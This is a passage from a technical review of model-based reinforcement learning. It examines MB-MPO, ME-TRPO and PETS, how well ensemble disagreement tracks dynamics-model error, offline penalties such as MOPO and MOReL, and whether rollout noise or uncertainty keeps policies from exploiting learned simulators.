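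The other reason is that the bias is the same for every state and action. A policy can exploit a model's error only if the error makes some movements look better than others. If the model adds the same amount of speed whatever the cheetah does, the predicted return of most policies rises together, and the optimiser gains little by choosing one over another. The test therefore mostly measures how well a method learns from a badly distorted simulator.

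An independent check would help here, and the benchmark of Wang and colleagues comes fairly close, although Clavera and Abbeel are also among its authors. They added random noise to Half Cheetah's observations or actions and measured how much each method's score fell:

| Noise (standard deviation) | MB-MPO | ME-TRPO | PETS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations, 0.1 | −35% | −82% | −33% |
| Observations, 0.01 | −0.1% | −39% | −14% |
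| Actions, 0.1 | −7% | −42% | −13% |

MB-MPO again performed much better than ME-TRPO, and about as well as PETS or better. But a policy cannot exploit random noise either. To test exploitation directly, an experimenter could give each ensemble member one error that stays fixed for the whole run, such as predicting too high a speed for a particular movement, and record whether the shared policy learns that movement.

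### Training without adaptation

To isolate the effect of the inner step, Clavera and colleagues ran MB-MPO on Half Cheetah with $\alpha = 0.001$ and with $\alpha = 0$, which removes adaptation. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, five times as long as in their main comparisons. With adaptation, all three seeds (repeats with different random numbers) steadily reached maximum performance. Without it, training was unstable and results varied between seeds, from proper learning to getting stuck at a suboptimal behaviour or unlearning a good one.

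The unlearning is consistent with exploitation, since the policy had already found a good behaviour and further training on the learned models made it worse. But the test didn't compare predicted returns with real ones, so unstable optimisation could also be the cause.

Setting $\alpha$ to zero removes both the adaptive objective and the tailored data collection, because all five adapted policies become identical to the shared policy. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the instability came from the change in objective and how much from less varied data.

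Clavera and colleagues describe ME-TRPO as the special case of MB-MPO without adaptation, which is only roughly true. With $\alpha = 0$, MB-MPO still uses one member for each whole rollout, while ME-TRPO switches members at every step and ends rounds by a vote. Kurutach and colleagues had already seen policies overfit to individual members when each rollout used only one. MB-MPO without adaptation may therefore be less stable than ME-TRPO, which would make adaptation look more valuable than it is.

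Three seeds are also very few. If MB-MPO failed on a third of seeds, three runs would still all succeed about 30% of the time. The paper's other results are averages over at least three seeds.

### Performance, data and computing time

Clavera and colleagues compared MB-MPO with four model-free methods (DDPG, TRPO, PPO and ACKTR) on six MuJoCo tasks with episodes of 200 steps. The tasks were Swimmer, Half Cheetah, Walker2d, Hopper, Ant and reaching with a simulated seven-joint arm. MB-MPO matched the final performance of the model-free methods with much less data. It needed 20 to 50 times less on Swimmer and the arm, and about 100 times less on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d. A robot would take about 30 minutes to collect the data for the easier tasks and about 90 minutes for the harder ones.

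MB-MPO also learned faster than ME-TRPO and reached better final policies, most clearly on the complex tasks. Nagabandi and colleagues' planner failed completely on Hopper. *When to Trust Your Model* criticizes ME-TRPO's short episodes, and the same criticism applies to these comparisons. The run with 1,000 steps partly addresses it, but only for Half Cheetah.

MB-MPO's advantage over ME-TRPO mostly held up in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, where Creager counts 8 wins for MB-MPO, 3 for ME-TRPO and 7 ties. He still asks whether meta-learning is the right tool for model bias and, if so, whether MAML is the right form of it. The experiments don't settle this because they combine an ensemble, an adaptive objective and a different way of collecting data. Adding models to the ensemble also raised MB-MPO's returns on Half Cheetah, with diminishing gains.

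Estimates of the computing cost vary widely. Clavera and colleagues report that MB-MPO took 7 hours to reach its best performance on Half Cheetah, against 5.5 hours for TRPO with 70 times as much data. They call this 20% more, but it is 27%. Wang and colleagues measured much longer times for 200,000 real steps:

| Task | MB-MPO (hours) | ME-TRPO (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 17.4 | 5.2 |
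| Ant | 55.2 | 3.5 |

MB-MPO ran on eight processors without a graphics card, while ME-TRPO used four processors and a graphics card, so part of the difference is due to hardware. But Zhang and colleagues, including Clavera, found that ME-TRPO generally converged in less time than MB-MPO in both sequential and parallel versions. MB-MPO's better use of real data therefore matters most when that data is hard to collect.

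### Adapting after training

The policy MB-MPO outputs responds only to the current state and doesn't learn from how the real robot behaves. Later methods train policies that do learn from it. Much of this work is in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy has to be trained on a fixed dataset, with no more data collected before deployment. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) trains a recurrent policy, which keeps a memory of earlier states and actions, on an ensemble of learned models. Two earlier methods, MAPLE and MoDAP, do something similar. If the robot slips on its first long stride, such a policy can infer that the ground has poor grip and shorten the next stride.

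The reasoning is similar to the original objection to robust training. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for considering several plausible environments and treating unfamiliar actions as uncertain rather than assuming they are bad. The policy can then use its memory to correct itself as it interacts with the real environment.

This adaptation works well only if the ensemble contains a model close to the real dynamics. MAPLE trains many networks on the same data from different random weights. *Model Generation with Provable Coverability for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that this doesn't guarantee such a model, and that policies usually adapt poorly to environments unlike those they trained in. MB-MPO creates its models in much the same way. If all five predict good grip on a slippery floor, the policy has never practised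 adapting to a slip.

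## How closely disagreement tracks the model's real error

An ensemble guards against policy exploitation only to the extent that its members disagree where their predictions are wrong. If all five members predict good grip on a slippery floor, for example, their disagreement is low even though they are all wrong. On simulated robots, members mostly disagree where they are wrong, but on one of the two robots where this link was measured directly, it was clearly weaker for policies that exploited the model.

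### Members as samples from a posterior

The usual argument for trusting disagreement comes from Bayesian statistics. It starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible dynamics models before any data arrive, and updates it with the dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

$$p(\phi \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D} \mid \phi)\, p(\phi)$$

The updated distribution, the *posterior*, favours weights $\phi$ that explain the data well. Where the data determine what happens next, all the probable networks make nearly the same prediction. Elsewhere their predictions differ, and the spread is the epistemic uncertainty.

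Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a large neural network. Chua and colleagues therefore treat the members of a bootstrapped ensemble as a handful of plausible samples from it, and average them with equal weight:

$$p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, \mathcal{D}) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, \phi_k)$$

They prefer ensembles to other approximations because ensembles are simple, add no settings to tune and still give reasonable uncertainty estimates.

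They illustrate this with a sine curve, from which they drew 2,000 points with inputs between $-2\pi$ and $-\pi$ or between $\pi$ and $2\pi$, leaving a gap of width $2\pi$ in the middle. They added noise whose size varied along the curve. They then trained a probabilistic ensemble on these points and plotted two of its members, which agree near the data and tend to disagree far from it, as samples from a posterior should.

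The test has only one input, while a Half Cheetah model has 23 (17 for the state and six for the action), and "near the data" is much harder to define in 23 dimensions. The plot also doesn't compare the size of the disagreement with that of the error. A second plot, of angular velocity on the cart-pole after 100 trials, comes closer to real use. The ensemble's uncertainty was lower at common speeds than at extreme ones, for which it had little data. Clavera and colleagues saw a similar pattern on their two-dimensional point task. It is encouraging that disagreement grows where data is scarce, but it can guard against exploitation only if it grows where the model is wrong.

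### The part of the error that disagreement leaves out

For squared error, the connection between disagreement and error is exact:

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\mu_k - y)^2}_{\text{average error of the members}} = \underbrace{(\bar\mu - y)^2}_{\text{error of the average}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\mu_k - \bar\mu)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

If the true velocity $y$ is 1.5, the five velocity predictions from earlier (1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and 0.8) have an average squared error of 0.27. Their mean, 1.0, has a squared error of 0.25, and the disagreement is 0.02. If the true velocity were 1.0 instead, the mean would have no error, but the disagreement would still be 0.02.

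*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) uses the same identity for image classifiers. Taken literally, the identity means that disagreement measures how much averaging improves the prediction, not how much error remains afterward. The remaining error is what a policy trained on the average can exploit.

In practice, disagreement and error often rise together because a lack of data causes both. But members with the same architecture, inputs and data tend to share errors, so disagreement can be low where error is high. Exact Bayesian inference wouldn't solve this problem. If no setting of the weights can represent the true dynamics, for instance because the state leaves out contact information, more data makes the posterior concentrate on the best of the wrong models.

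### No prior where there is no data

Bayesian inference needs a prior, and a plain ensemble has no explicit one. Suppose a linear model predicts a robot's change in speed as $\theta_1 \times \text{push} + \theta_2 \times \text{slope}$, and all the data come from a flat floor, where the slope is 0. The data contain no information about $\theta_2$, so its posterior is the same as its prior. If that prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then on a slope of 3 the slope term alone should give the predictions a standard deviation of 3.

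In a plain ensemble, the training loss doesn't depend on $\theta_2$, so every member keeps its random initial value. If those values have a standard deviation of 0.1, the spread of their predictions on the slope is 0.3, ten times too small. With weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, $\theta_2$ shrinks to 0 in every member, so every member predicts that slopes make no difference. Bootstrapping doesn't help, because every resample still contains only flat-floor data.

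Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, raise this objection to bootstrapped ensembles in general. Their remedy is to give each member a second network, $p_k$, with random weights that training never changes. The member's prediction is the sum

$$f_k(x) = g_{\phi_k}(x) + p_k(x)$$

and training adjusts only $g_{\phi_k}$. Near the data, the trainable part makes up for whatever the random part adds, so the members agree. Away from the data, the random parts keep them apart. In the slope example, each member would get its own fixed $\theta_2$ drawn from the prior. Weight decay would shrink only the trainable part, and the spread on the slope would be 3, as it should be. For linear models with Gaussian noise, the three researchers prove that this recipe gives exact samples from the posterior, provided each member also trains on targets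 with fresh noise added.

The experiments with random priors test exploration. In one, an agent has to choose the same direction up to 60 times in a row, with a small penalty each time, before it gets any reward. An ensemble of 20 networks kept solving this task as it got longer only when the networks had random priors. In a cart-pole task that gives a reward only for balancing near the centre, no method without these priors earned a positive return.

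These networks estimated future reward and were trained in environments where the agent may not see any reward for a long time, so all members can learn to predict zero everywhere. A dynamics model gets an informative target at every step, so its members are less likely to converge on the same prediction. The remedy also makes disagreement far from the data depend on the scale of the random networks, which the experimenter has to choose. A larger scale produces more disagreement whether or not the model's errors are larger.

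*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) defends plain ensembles by arguing that they perform exact posterior averaging under empirical Bayes, in which the data determine the prior too. The prior that makes the data most probable puts all its weight on the networks that fit best. Because these networks all fit equally well, Bayes' rule leaves their weights unchanged, and the posterior equals the prior. An equal average over such networks is then an exact posterior average.

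This justifies giving the members equal weight, but it doesn't establish how much they should disagree. Five identical networks that fit the data perfectly would pass the same test with no disagreement. The original objection therefore still applies when the ensemble is used as a guard against exploitation.

Large networks may make disagreement a worse guide to the model's error. *Entropy-regularized Gradient Estimators for Approximate Bayesian Inference* cites work from 2023 and 2024 which found that ensemble members become more alike as the networks grow, partly because the trained network depends less on its initial weights. ME-TRPO's networks are large for their data, with about a million weights between the two hidden layers alone and 3,000 transitions in the first batch. However, much of the evidence comes from image classifiers trained on far more data, and abundant data also makes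 members agree.

### Other approximations inside PETS

If plain ensembles approximate the posterior badly, PETS should improve with something better. *Entropy-regularized Gradient Estimators for Approximate Bayesian Inference* tests this by letting the five networks influence each other during training. In its own method, ERGD, the weights of network $i$ move in the direction

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\big(\kappa_{ij}\,g_j + \beta\,r_{ij}\big)$$

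Here $\kappa_{ij}$ measures how similar networks $i$ and $j$ are, $g_j$ is the change that would make network $j$ more probable under the posterior, and $r_{ij}$ is the change that would make network $i$ less similar to network $j$. The first term pulls the networks towards probable weights, and the second pushes similar networks apart. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives an older method called SVGD. The PETS runs used $\beta = 1.6$, which pushes similar networks apart more strongly. A third method, kde-WGD, also pushes similar networks apart, but the only gradient it uses to update each network is that network's own. The table gives the average return per episode over all of training.

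| Training method | Cart-pole | Pusher | Half Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 195.7 ± 0.7 | −69.0 ± 1.0 | 5,394 ± 1,441 |
| SVGD | 197.3 ± 2.1 | −53.3 ± 1.3 | 3,600 ± 293 |
| kde-WGD | 196.9 ± 0.3 | −45.4 ± 3.2 | 5,179 ± 644 |
| ERGD | 196.9 ± 0.5 | −49.5 ± 0.6 | 6,185 ± 908 |

The Half Cheetah and Pusher figures come from only two runs each, and the cart-pole figures from three. On Half Cheetah, ERGD's lead of 791 is well within the plain ensemble's error bar, and SVGD, which also pushes members apart, did much worse. On Pusher, all the alternatives beat the plain ensemble, mostly by far more than the error bars. The plain ensemble's members may have been too similar on this task, but two runs are too few to establish this.

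Dropout takes less computation than an ensemble because it needs only one network. It switches off a random subset of the network's units at every training step. If the switching continues at prediction time, each random subset acts as a separate ensemble member. Osband and colleagues object that the share of units to switch off is a fixed setting. They prove that the spread of predictions stays the same if the dataset contains every transition a thousand times instead of once, whereas a posterior would narrow. They admit that the example is somewhat contrived, and later versions of dropout adjust the share to the data.

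Huang, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Probabilistic Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined the two ideas. Their method, DPETS, trains five networks and draws a small set of dropout patterns at the start of each episode, which it then keeps fixed. They also ran it with ordinary dropout and with PETS's bootstrapped ensemble in place of this combination:

| Task | Five networks, fixed dropout patterns | Ordinary dropout | Bootstrapped ensemble |
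|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher | −63 ± 7 | −85 ± 8 | −80 ± 26 |
| Half Cheetah | 25,094 ± 14,872 | 7,262 ± 370 | 21,583 ± 12,059 |
| Hopper | 3,428 ± 252 | 1,968 ± 325 | 2,395 ± 405 |
| Walker2d | 4,151 ± 242 | 3,418 ± 254 | 3,572 ± 316 |
| Ant | 8,420 ± 554 | 930 ± 5 | 844 ± 71 |

The bootstrapped ensemble beat ordinary dropout on four of these five tasks, but the gaps on Pusher and Walker2d are smaller than the error bars. Combining the two methods gave the best results on all five. These scores are average maximum returns over three runs, so they overstate how well unstable methods perform. The Half Cheetah scores are also suspicious because their error bars are more than half the mean. Huang and colleagues call the gait that DPETS learned on a noisy version of the task "not very realistic", and some runs may have exploited a flaw in MuJoCo itself.

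Huang and colleagues compared the spread of the predictions with their actual errors in a single rollout of Half Cheetah with added disturbances. PETS's predictions were uncertain even where they were accurate, while DPETS's were highly uncertain only in a few states, where they were far from the truth. This suggests that DPETS's spread is a better warning of error, but one rollout is weak evidence. PETS's spread also includes the noise that its networks predict, so the comparison doesn't measure disagreement alone.

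The two tables, by contrast, contain only returns, which are poor evidence of how well disagreement tracks error. A method can raise returns because its average prediction is more accurate, even if its disagreement is no better a sign of error.

### Whether one network knows as much

Abe and colleagues asked whether disagreement adds anything to the uncertainty that a single network can express. They used image classifiers, which output a probability for each class. An ensemble's total uncertainty is the average uncertainty of its members plus the disagreement between them, as it is with dynamics models.

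In one study, five-member ensembles disagreed more about images from unfamiliar collections than about familiar ones, as the usual argument predicts. But when the individual networks were equally unsure about the familiar and unfamiliar images being compared, the ensembles disagreed almost equally about both. The remaining differences were a few percentage points at most or not statistically significant. The pattern held for ten ensembles trained on CIFAR10, a small standard dataset, and three trained on ImageNet, a much larger one. A single larger network also reproduced the ensembles' benefits on unfamiliar images.

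This may not carry over to dynamics models. Each member of an ME-TRPO or MB-MPO ensemble outputs a single prediction with no uncertainty, so disagreement between members is the only warning. PETS's networks do output a variance, but Chua and colleagues found that it could take arbitrary values away from the data. The 2018 methods also start with a few thousand transitions or fewer, which a larger network might overfit. *Entropy-regularized Gradient Estimators for Approximate Bayesian Inference* raises the same concern about small datasets.

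### Correlations with the true error

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how well several uncertainty measures track a dynamics model's error. They trained ensembles of probabilistic networks on D4RL, a public collection of datasets recorded from simulated robots under policies ranging from random to expert.

Their first test used data from the same robot under a different policy. For the second, they trained policies inside the learned model with no guard and kept the five whose returns the model overestimated most. They recorded the states and actions of these policies in the model, loaded each state and action pair into MuJoCo, and compared the model's predicted next state with the true one. This test therefore directly measures disagreement under model exploitation. The table gives rank correlations, where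 1 means the warning and the squared error put all steps in the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Warning | Half Cheetah, other datasets | Hopper, other datasets | Half Cheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the whole ensemble | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Largest gap between two members' means | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
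| Largest variance any member predicts | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Variance of the members' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one member from the rest | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The first row is the square root of the total variance, so it includes both disagreement and predicted noise. The second uses only disagreement, and the third only predicted noise. The last two compare the members' full probability distributions and barely track the model's real error on Half Cheetah, probably because they are very sensitive to errors in the predicted variances.

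Disagreement is clearly informative about the model's error, but on Half Cheetah the best correlation between the two falls from 0.82 on other datasets to 0.61 for exploiting policies. Lu and colleagues conclude that detecting these errors needs further work. If error and disagreement were jointly normal, about 1% of the worst tenth of errors would come with below-average disagreement at a rank correlation of 0.82, compared with about 9% at 0.61.

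These policies were trained without a penalty on disagreement. Training with one tends to push a policy toward the remaining 9%, where the error is large but the disagreement is small. The correlation would probably be lower for such a policy, so 0.61 may overstate how well disagreement tracks error when it is used as a guard.

The third row also fits what Abe and colleagues found in image classifiers. The variance that individual networks predict tracked the model's error almost as well as the disagreement between them did, even though MuJoCo has no real noise to predict. This is probably because a network also learns to predict a large variance where it fits the training data badly, such as when a foot hits the ground. However, the comparison doesn't show how well a single network would do, because the warning still uses the largest variance predicted by any network in the ensemble.

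### Spikes, distance and the number of members

Errors in these rollouts came in spikes rather than growing steadily, and the simulated robot often returned to a plausible state afterward. Lu and colleagues therefore also tested how well the warnings detected large errors. They marked the largest 10% of errors as events and measured how often a random event got a higher warning than a random other step. With the standard deviation of the whole ensemble as the warning, this happened 90% of the time. For the largest 1% of errors, the figure was 93%, but false alarms are hard to avoid when events are this rare. Averaged over possible thresholds, only about a quarter of the alarms were real.

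They repeated the test using each state and action's distance from the nearest one in the dataset instead of the model's error. The standard deviation flagged the most distant 10% of steps less reliably, at 79%, and unlike in the sine-curve test, it was sometimes low far from the data. Low disagreement there may be harmless or even useful, since the networks can be right about unfamiliar movements, and a policy that avoids all of those can't improve much on its data. But networks sometimes map very different inputs to nearly the same internal representation, and then the members may agree for no good reason. A good correlation between disagreement and error near one policy therefore doesn't guarantee a good one elsewhere, as the failure under random actions in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* also showed.

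Adding members to the ensemble didn't reliably make disagreement track the model's real error more closely. Lu and colleagues found that the correlation rose with ensemble size in some settings and fell in others, depending on the robot, the data and the uncertainty measure. When they tuned the size separately for 12 datasets, allowing up to 15 members, the best values ranged from 6 to 13.

Adding members also changes the scale of some disagreement measures. If the members' predictions of one number follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, the largest gap between two of them averages 2.3 with five members and 3.7 with 20. The standard deviation across members rises only from 0.84 to 0.96 on average. A threshold or penalty weight based on the largest gap and tuned for five members would therefore be much too strict for 20. This partly explains why Lu and colleagues recommend the standard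 deviation, which changed least in their tests.

### From a warning to a penalty

Lu and colleagues were studying offline reinforcement learning, where the policy gets no chance to correct the model with new data, so exploitation is more dangerous. Two methods from 2020 built explicit guards for this setting. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward at every simulated step:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda \max_k \|\Sigma_k(s,a)\|_F$$

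Here $\Sigma_k$ contains the variances that member $k$ predicts, $\|\cdot\|_F$ measures their overall size, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. MOReL uses disagreement instead. When the largest gap between two members' means exceeds a threshold, the simulated robot enters a final state with a negative reward. With a threshold of 1, a rollout would continue where the five velocity predictions range from 0.8 to 1.2 and end where they range from −1 to 3.

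Both methods guarantee that a policy's penalised return in the model never exceeds its true return, provided the penalty is always at least as large as the overestimate that the model's error can cause. But computing the error requires the true dynamics, so both methods use an uncertainty estimate instead, and the guarantee fails wherever that estimate is too small.

In *One Risk to Rule Them All*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022) train the policy on pessimistic draws from the ensemble's predictions instead of adding a separate penalty. They assume that the ensemble approximates the posterior over dynamics. If the members' means vary with standard deviation $\sigma_E$ and each member adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma_A$, the next state has variance $\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_E^2$. One of their rules keeps only the worst 10% of outcomes, whose average lies about 1.75 standard deviations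 below the mean. With $\sigma_A = 0.3$, this lowers the prediction by about 0.6 when $\sigma_E = 0.1$ and by about 1.8 when $\sigma_E = 1$.

A one-step task illustrates the pessimistic rule. Ordinary averaging over the ensemble selected an action outside the dataset, where the predicted reward was highest. The pessimistic rule selected an action close to the data with a less variable outcome. The rule works only if the ensemble's disagreement, $\sigma_E$, is large where the model is wrong, so it doesn't guard against errors that all members share.

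These guards often work well on D4RL, but their success is weaker evidence than it seems that disagreement tracks the model's real error. The table shows average scores over 12 datasets from three robots, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

| Method | Guard | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| MOPO, rerun by Lu and colleagues | Largest predicted variance | 34.2 |
| Lu and colleagues, one setting for all datasets | Standard deviation of the whole ensemble | 49.0 |
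| Lu and colleagues, tuned for each dataset | Chosen by the tuning | 65.2 |
| MOReL | Largest gap between members | 64.4 |
| COMBO | Cautious estimates of future reward | 64.1 |

MOPO's penalty doesn't contain disagreement, so its results can't be evidence for using disagreement as a penalty. Scores also depend heavily on tuning. On the Hopper medium-expert dataset, MOPO scored 24.9, while a tuned version with the same type of penalty scored 105.8. The tuned version used a much larger penalty weight $\lambda$, more ensemble members, and rollouts of 43 steps instead of at most 5.

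Tuning selected the standard deviation or variance of the whole ensemble on nine of the 12 datasets, which modestly supports the disagreement measures that correlate better with the model's real error. But the tuning presumably needed scores from the real environment, which someone with only a fixed dataset wouldn't have.

COMBO reached about the same average score as MOReL and the tuned version without estimating the model's uncertainty. Instead, it lowers its estimates of future reward for simulated data. The comparison is rough because MOReL's score comes from a newer, better release of the datasets. Lu and colleagues consider it unclear whether COMBO does well because other methods' uncertainty estimates are badly calibrated, because the code differs, or because uncertainty penalties are limited in general.

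### When the dynamics are perfect

Sims and colleagues reported in 2024 that some offline methods fail even with a perfect dynamics model. A policy has no model errors to exploit in that case, so the failures must have another cause. If penalties help by preventing model exploitation, a perfect model should make them unnecessary.

The short rollouts of these methods may explain this. MOPO simulates at most five steps at a time and uses a separate value network to estimate all the reward that would follow. The value network never trains on what happens after states that appear only at the end of a rollout, so its estimates for those states are guesses, and the policy moves towards the states with the highest guesses. This is the same selection effect as with dynamics models, except that the policy exploits errors in the value network.

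A penalty on unfamiliar states can also suppress the value network's errors as a side effect. With perfect dynamics there is no disagreement and so no penalty, which leaves those errors unchecked. Some of the apparent protection against a faulty dynamics model may therefore be protection against a faulty value network. The 2018 methods are less exposed to this problem because they add up simulated rewards directly, over whole episodes in ME-TRPO and MB-MPO and up to the planning horizon in PETS. For the same reason, the success of offline penalties is weaker evidence about these three methods than the correlations with true error are.

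## Whether the policy benefits from uncertainty or from added noise

ME-TRPO and PETS simulate rollouts with randomly chosen ensemble members and don't penalise disagreement between them. The simulated robot therefore moves more erratically where the members disagree. This may help the policy because the added variation reflects uncertainty about the dynamics, but it may also help simply because it is noise. If any random noise of the same size made a model's errors harder to exploit, a single network with added noise could replace the ensemble.

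### A fixed world and a switching model

Resampling the ensemble member at every step (TS1 in PETS) represents uncertainty about the dynamics poorly. The real dynamics are unknown but stay the same from step to step, whereas a resampled rollout keeps switching between models.

Suppose a robot moves 1 unit per step, and an ensemble has two members, one that always predicts 1.1 and one that always predicts 0.9. After 100 steps, the robot has covered 100 units. A fixed-member rollout ends at 110 or 90, so it is off by 10 units either way. In a resampled rollout, the errors of +0.1 and −0.1 come in random order and mostly cancel. The end point is 100 on average, with a standard deviation of $0.1 \times \sqrt{100} = 1$.

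Someone with only the two members can't tell that the truth lies halfway between them. As far as that person knows, either member could be right, so an end point near 110 should be taken seriously. If there is a ditch at 105, half of the fixed-member rollouts reach it. A resampled rollout reaches it only if it draws the faster member at least 75 times out of 100, which happens about once in 3.5 million rollouts.

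Resampling also makes the robot look more random than it is. The real robot in this example ends at exactly 100 every time, so a standard deviation of 1 overstates its randomness, even though it understates our uncertainty about where the robot will end. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) shows this effect on a toy system, where resampled rollouts quickly spread out further than real ones.

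The example is extreme because each member's error has the same sign at every step. A trained network's error changes with the state. If its sign flipped unpredictably from step to step, a fixed-member rollout would also end only about 1 unit off, so the two ways of simulating would give similar results.

In the example, resampling produces the same average path as using the mean of the two predictions, but with noise around it. Researchers can therefore test whether the noise matters by simulating with the mean alone.

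### Six ways to simulate from five networks

Kurutach and colleagues ran this comparison for ME-TRPO with five members. They changed only how the rollouts get their next state, so the vote that ends each round stayed the same.

| How the rollout gets its next state | Does the model add noise at each step? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| From a member drawn anew at every step | Yes | Most robust across tasks |
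| From a normal distribution fitted to the five predictions | Yes | Keeps an estimate of uncertainty, which the paper recommends |
| Mean of the five predictions | No | Didn't prevent overfitting |
| Median of the five predictions | No | Didn't prevent overfitting |
| From one member, drawn once per rollout | No | Left room to overfit to one or more members |
| From the same member in every rollout | No | Comparison without an ensemble in the rollouts |

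On Half Cheetah, the policies trained on the mean or median got worse in later iterations. The median result is surprising because a single member's wild overestimate can't move the median. If one member predicts a speed of 30 and the other four predict 4, the median is 4. The policy must have found errors that remain in the median, perhaps because several members share them. The mean or median of five networks is still one fixed function with its own errors, and the policy has many thousands of simulated steps to find them.

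These results fit the noise explanation well. The two methods the paper recommends both add noise at every step, while the mean, the median and the fixed-member rollouts don't. If the main benefit came from representing uncertainty accurately, fixed-member rollouts should have done best, since each one uses a single candidate model of the real dynamics throughout.

Fixed-member rollouts may also have done worse because they let the policy exploit each member's errors separately. In the two-member example, the faster member's rollouts are at 55 after 50 steps and the slower member's are at 45. The policy can learn one behaviour around 55 and another around 45, each suited to the errors of the member that leads there. Resampling makes this harder because every member makes predictions from the same states.

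But the ablation doesn't rule out the uncertainty explanation either, because the injected noise is still largest where the members disagree. In the earlier example of five velocity predictions, switching between members adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.14 near the data and 1.4 far from it, so a policy encounters ten times as much noise in unfamiliar states. Kurutach and colleagues conclude that estimating model uncertainty is the principled way to avoid overfitting. Their experiment can't separate the benefit of estimating uncertainty from that of noise in general, because none of the six variants adds noise unrelated to disagreement. The evidence also consists of learning curves without final scores.

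*Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* is a current example of an approach similar to the fitted normal distribution. Its planner uses a single matching Gaussian instead of sampling members. This Gaussian keeps the size and location of the members' disagreement but not their individual predictions. If ME-TRPO's policies benefit equally from the fitted distribution, the benefit doesn't depend on what any particular member predicts.

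In PETS, by contrast, a planner that used the mean prediction did nearly as well as one that used particles. PETS re-plans at every step, while ME-TRPO updates one policy many times between rounds of real data collection, so that policy has much more opportunity to fit the details of one fixed function. Noise may matter more for a policy trained this way than for a planner.

### How plain noise could block an exploit

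Noise can remove an exploit without containing any information about where the model is unreliable. Suppose a policy chooses where to put the robot's foot. The model wrongly predicts a reward of 20 at one spot, far from the data, and correctly predicts a reward of 5 at another, near the data. Both spots are 0.2 wide, and the reward everywhere else is 0. If the simulator adds normally distributed noise to the landing point, the foot often misses, and the average reward falls at both spots.

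| Noise (standard deviation) | Average at the false spot | Average at the real spot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 5 |
| 0.5 everywhere | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 far from the data, 0.05 near it | 3.2 | 4.8 |

Without noise, the policy chooses the false spot. Noise of the same size everywhere doesn't change this, because it reduces both averages by the same factor. The policy switches to the real spot only if the noise is larger far from the data, as it usually is when the noise comes from disagreement among the models.

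Uniform noise can still work if the false spot is narrower than the real one. If the real spot were 2 units wide, a noise level of 0.5 everywhere would leave its average at 4.8, while the false spot's average would drop to 3.2. Uniform noise therefore protects a policy if exploits require more precise movements than good behaviour does. Some exploits probably do, but a policy doesn't need precise movements to exploit a model that wrongly predicts a robot will gain speed from every longer stride.

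Before 2018, Gal and colleagues found that moment matching, which replaces a spread of predictions with a single Gaussian, sometimes helped their version of PILCO. They thought that this might smooth the objective. Chua and colleagues tested moment matching in PETS and found it unreliable on Half Cheetah, even though the Gaussian has the same mean and variance as the particles it replaces. The amount of noise therefore can't be all that matters, unless the poor results come only from particles that the Gaussian puts in states no ensemble member predicted.

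### Removing the noise and keeping the warning

If noise is what protects the policy, taking it out of the rollouts should do harm. Frauenknecht and colleagues took most of it out and used disagreement to decide when a rollout should stop. Their method, Infoprop, treats the members' predictions as noisy readings of one true distribution. Each simulated step works as follows:

1. Combine the members' predictions into one bell curve, with mean $\bar\mu$ and variance $\bar\sigma^2$. This variance estimates only the environment's own randomness.
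2. Measure the disagreement $\sigma_\Delta^2$, the variance of the members' means around $\bar\mu$.
3. Draw a next state $\hat s$ from a random member, as in TS1.
4. Estimate which real next state this draw corresponds to, and continue the rollout from there.
5. Stop if the draw says too little about the real state, or if too much information has been lost since the rollout began.

For a single number, the estimate in step 4 is a draw from a bell curve with mean and variance

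$$\bar\mu + w(\hat s - \bar\mu) \quad\text{and}\quad (1-w)\,\bar\sigma^2, \qquad w = \frac{\bar\sigma^2}{\bar\sigma^2 + \sigma_\Delta^2}$$

In the example with five velocity predictions, $\bar\mu$ is 1.0, the noise variance is 0.05 and the disagreement is 0.02, so $w = 0.71$. If the random member gives a velocity of 1.3, the mean moves back to 1.21, and the remaining variance is 0.014. Over many draws, the total variance is 0.05, compared with 0.07 under resampling, because the disagreement no longer adds to the spread.

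If the members predict no randomness, $w$ is 0 and the rollout follows their mean. Following the mean let the policy overfit in ME-TRPO. Infoprop differs from that variant of ME-TRPO mainly in its stopping rules. It ends a rollout when one step loses more information than 99% of the steps in the recorded data, or when the total information lost passes a limit.

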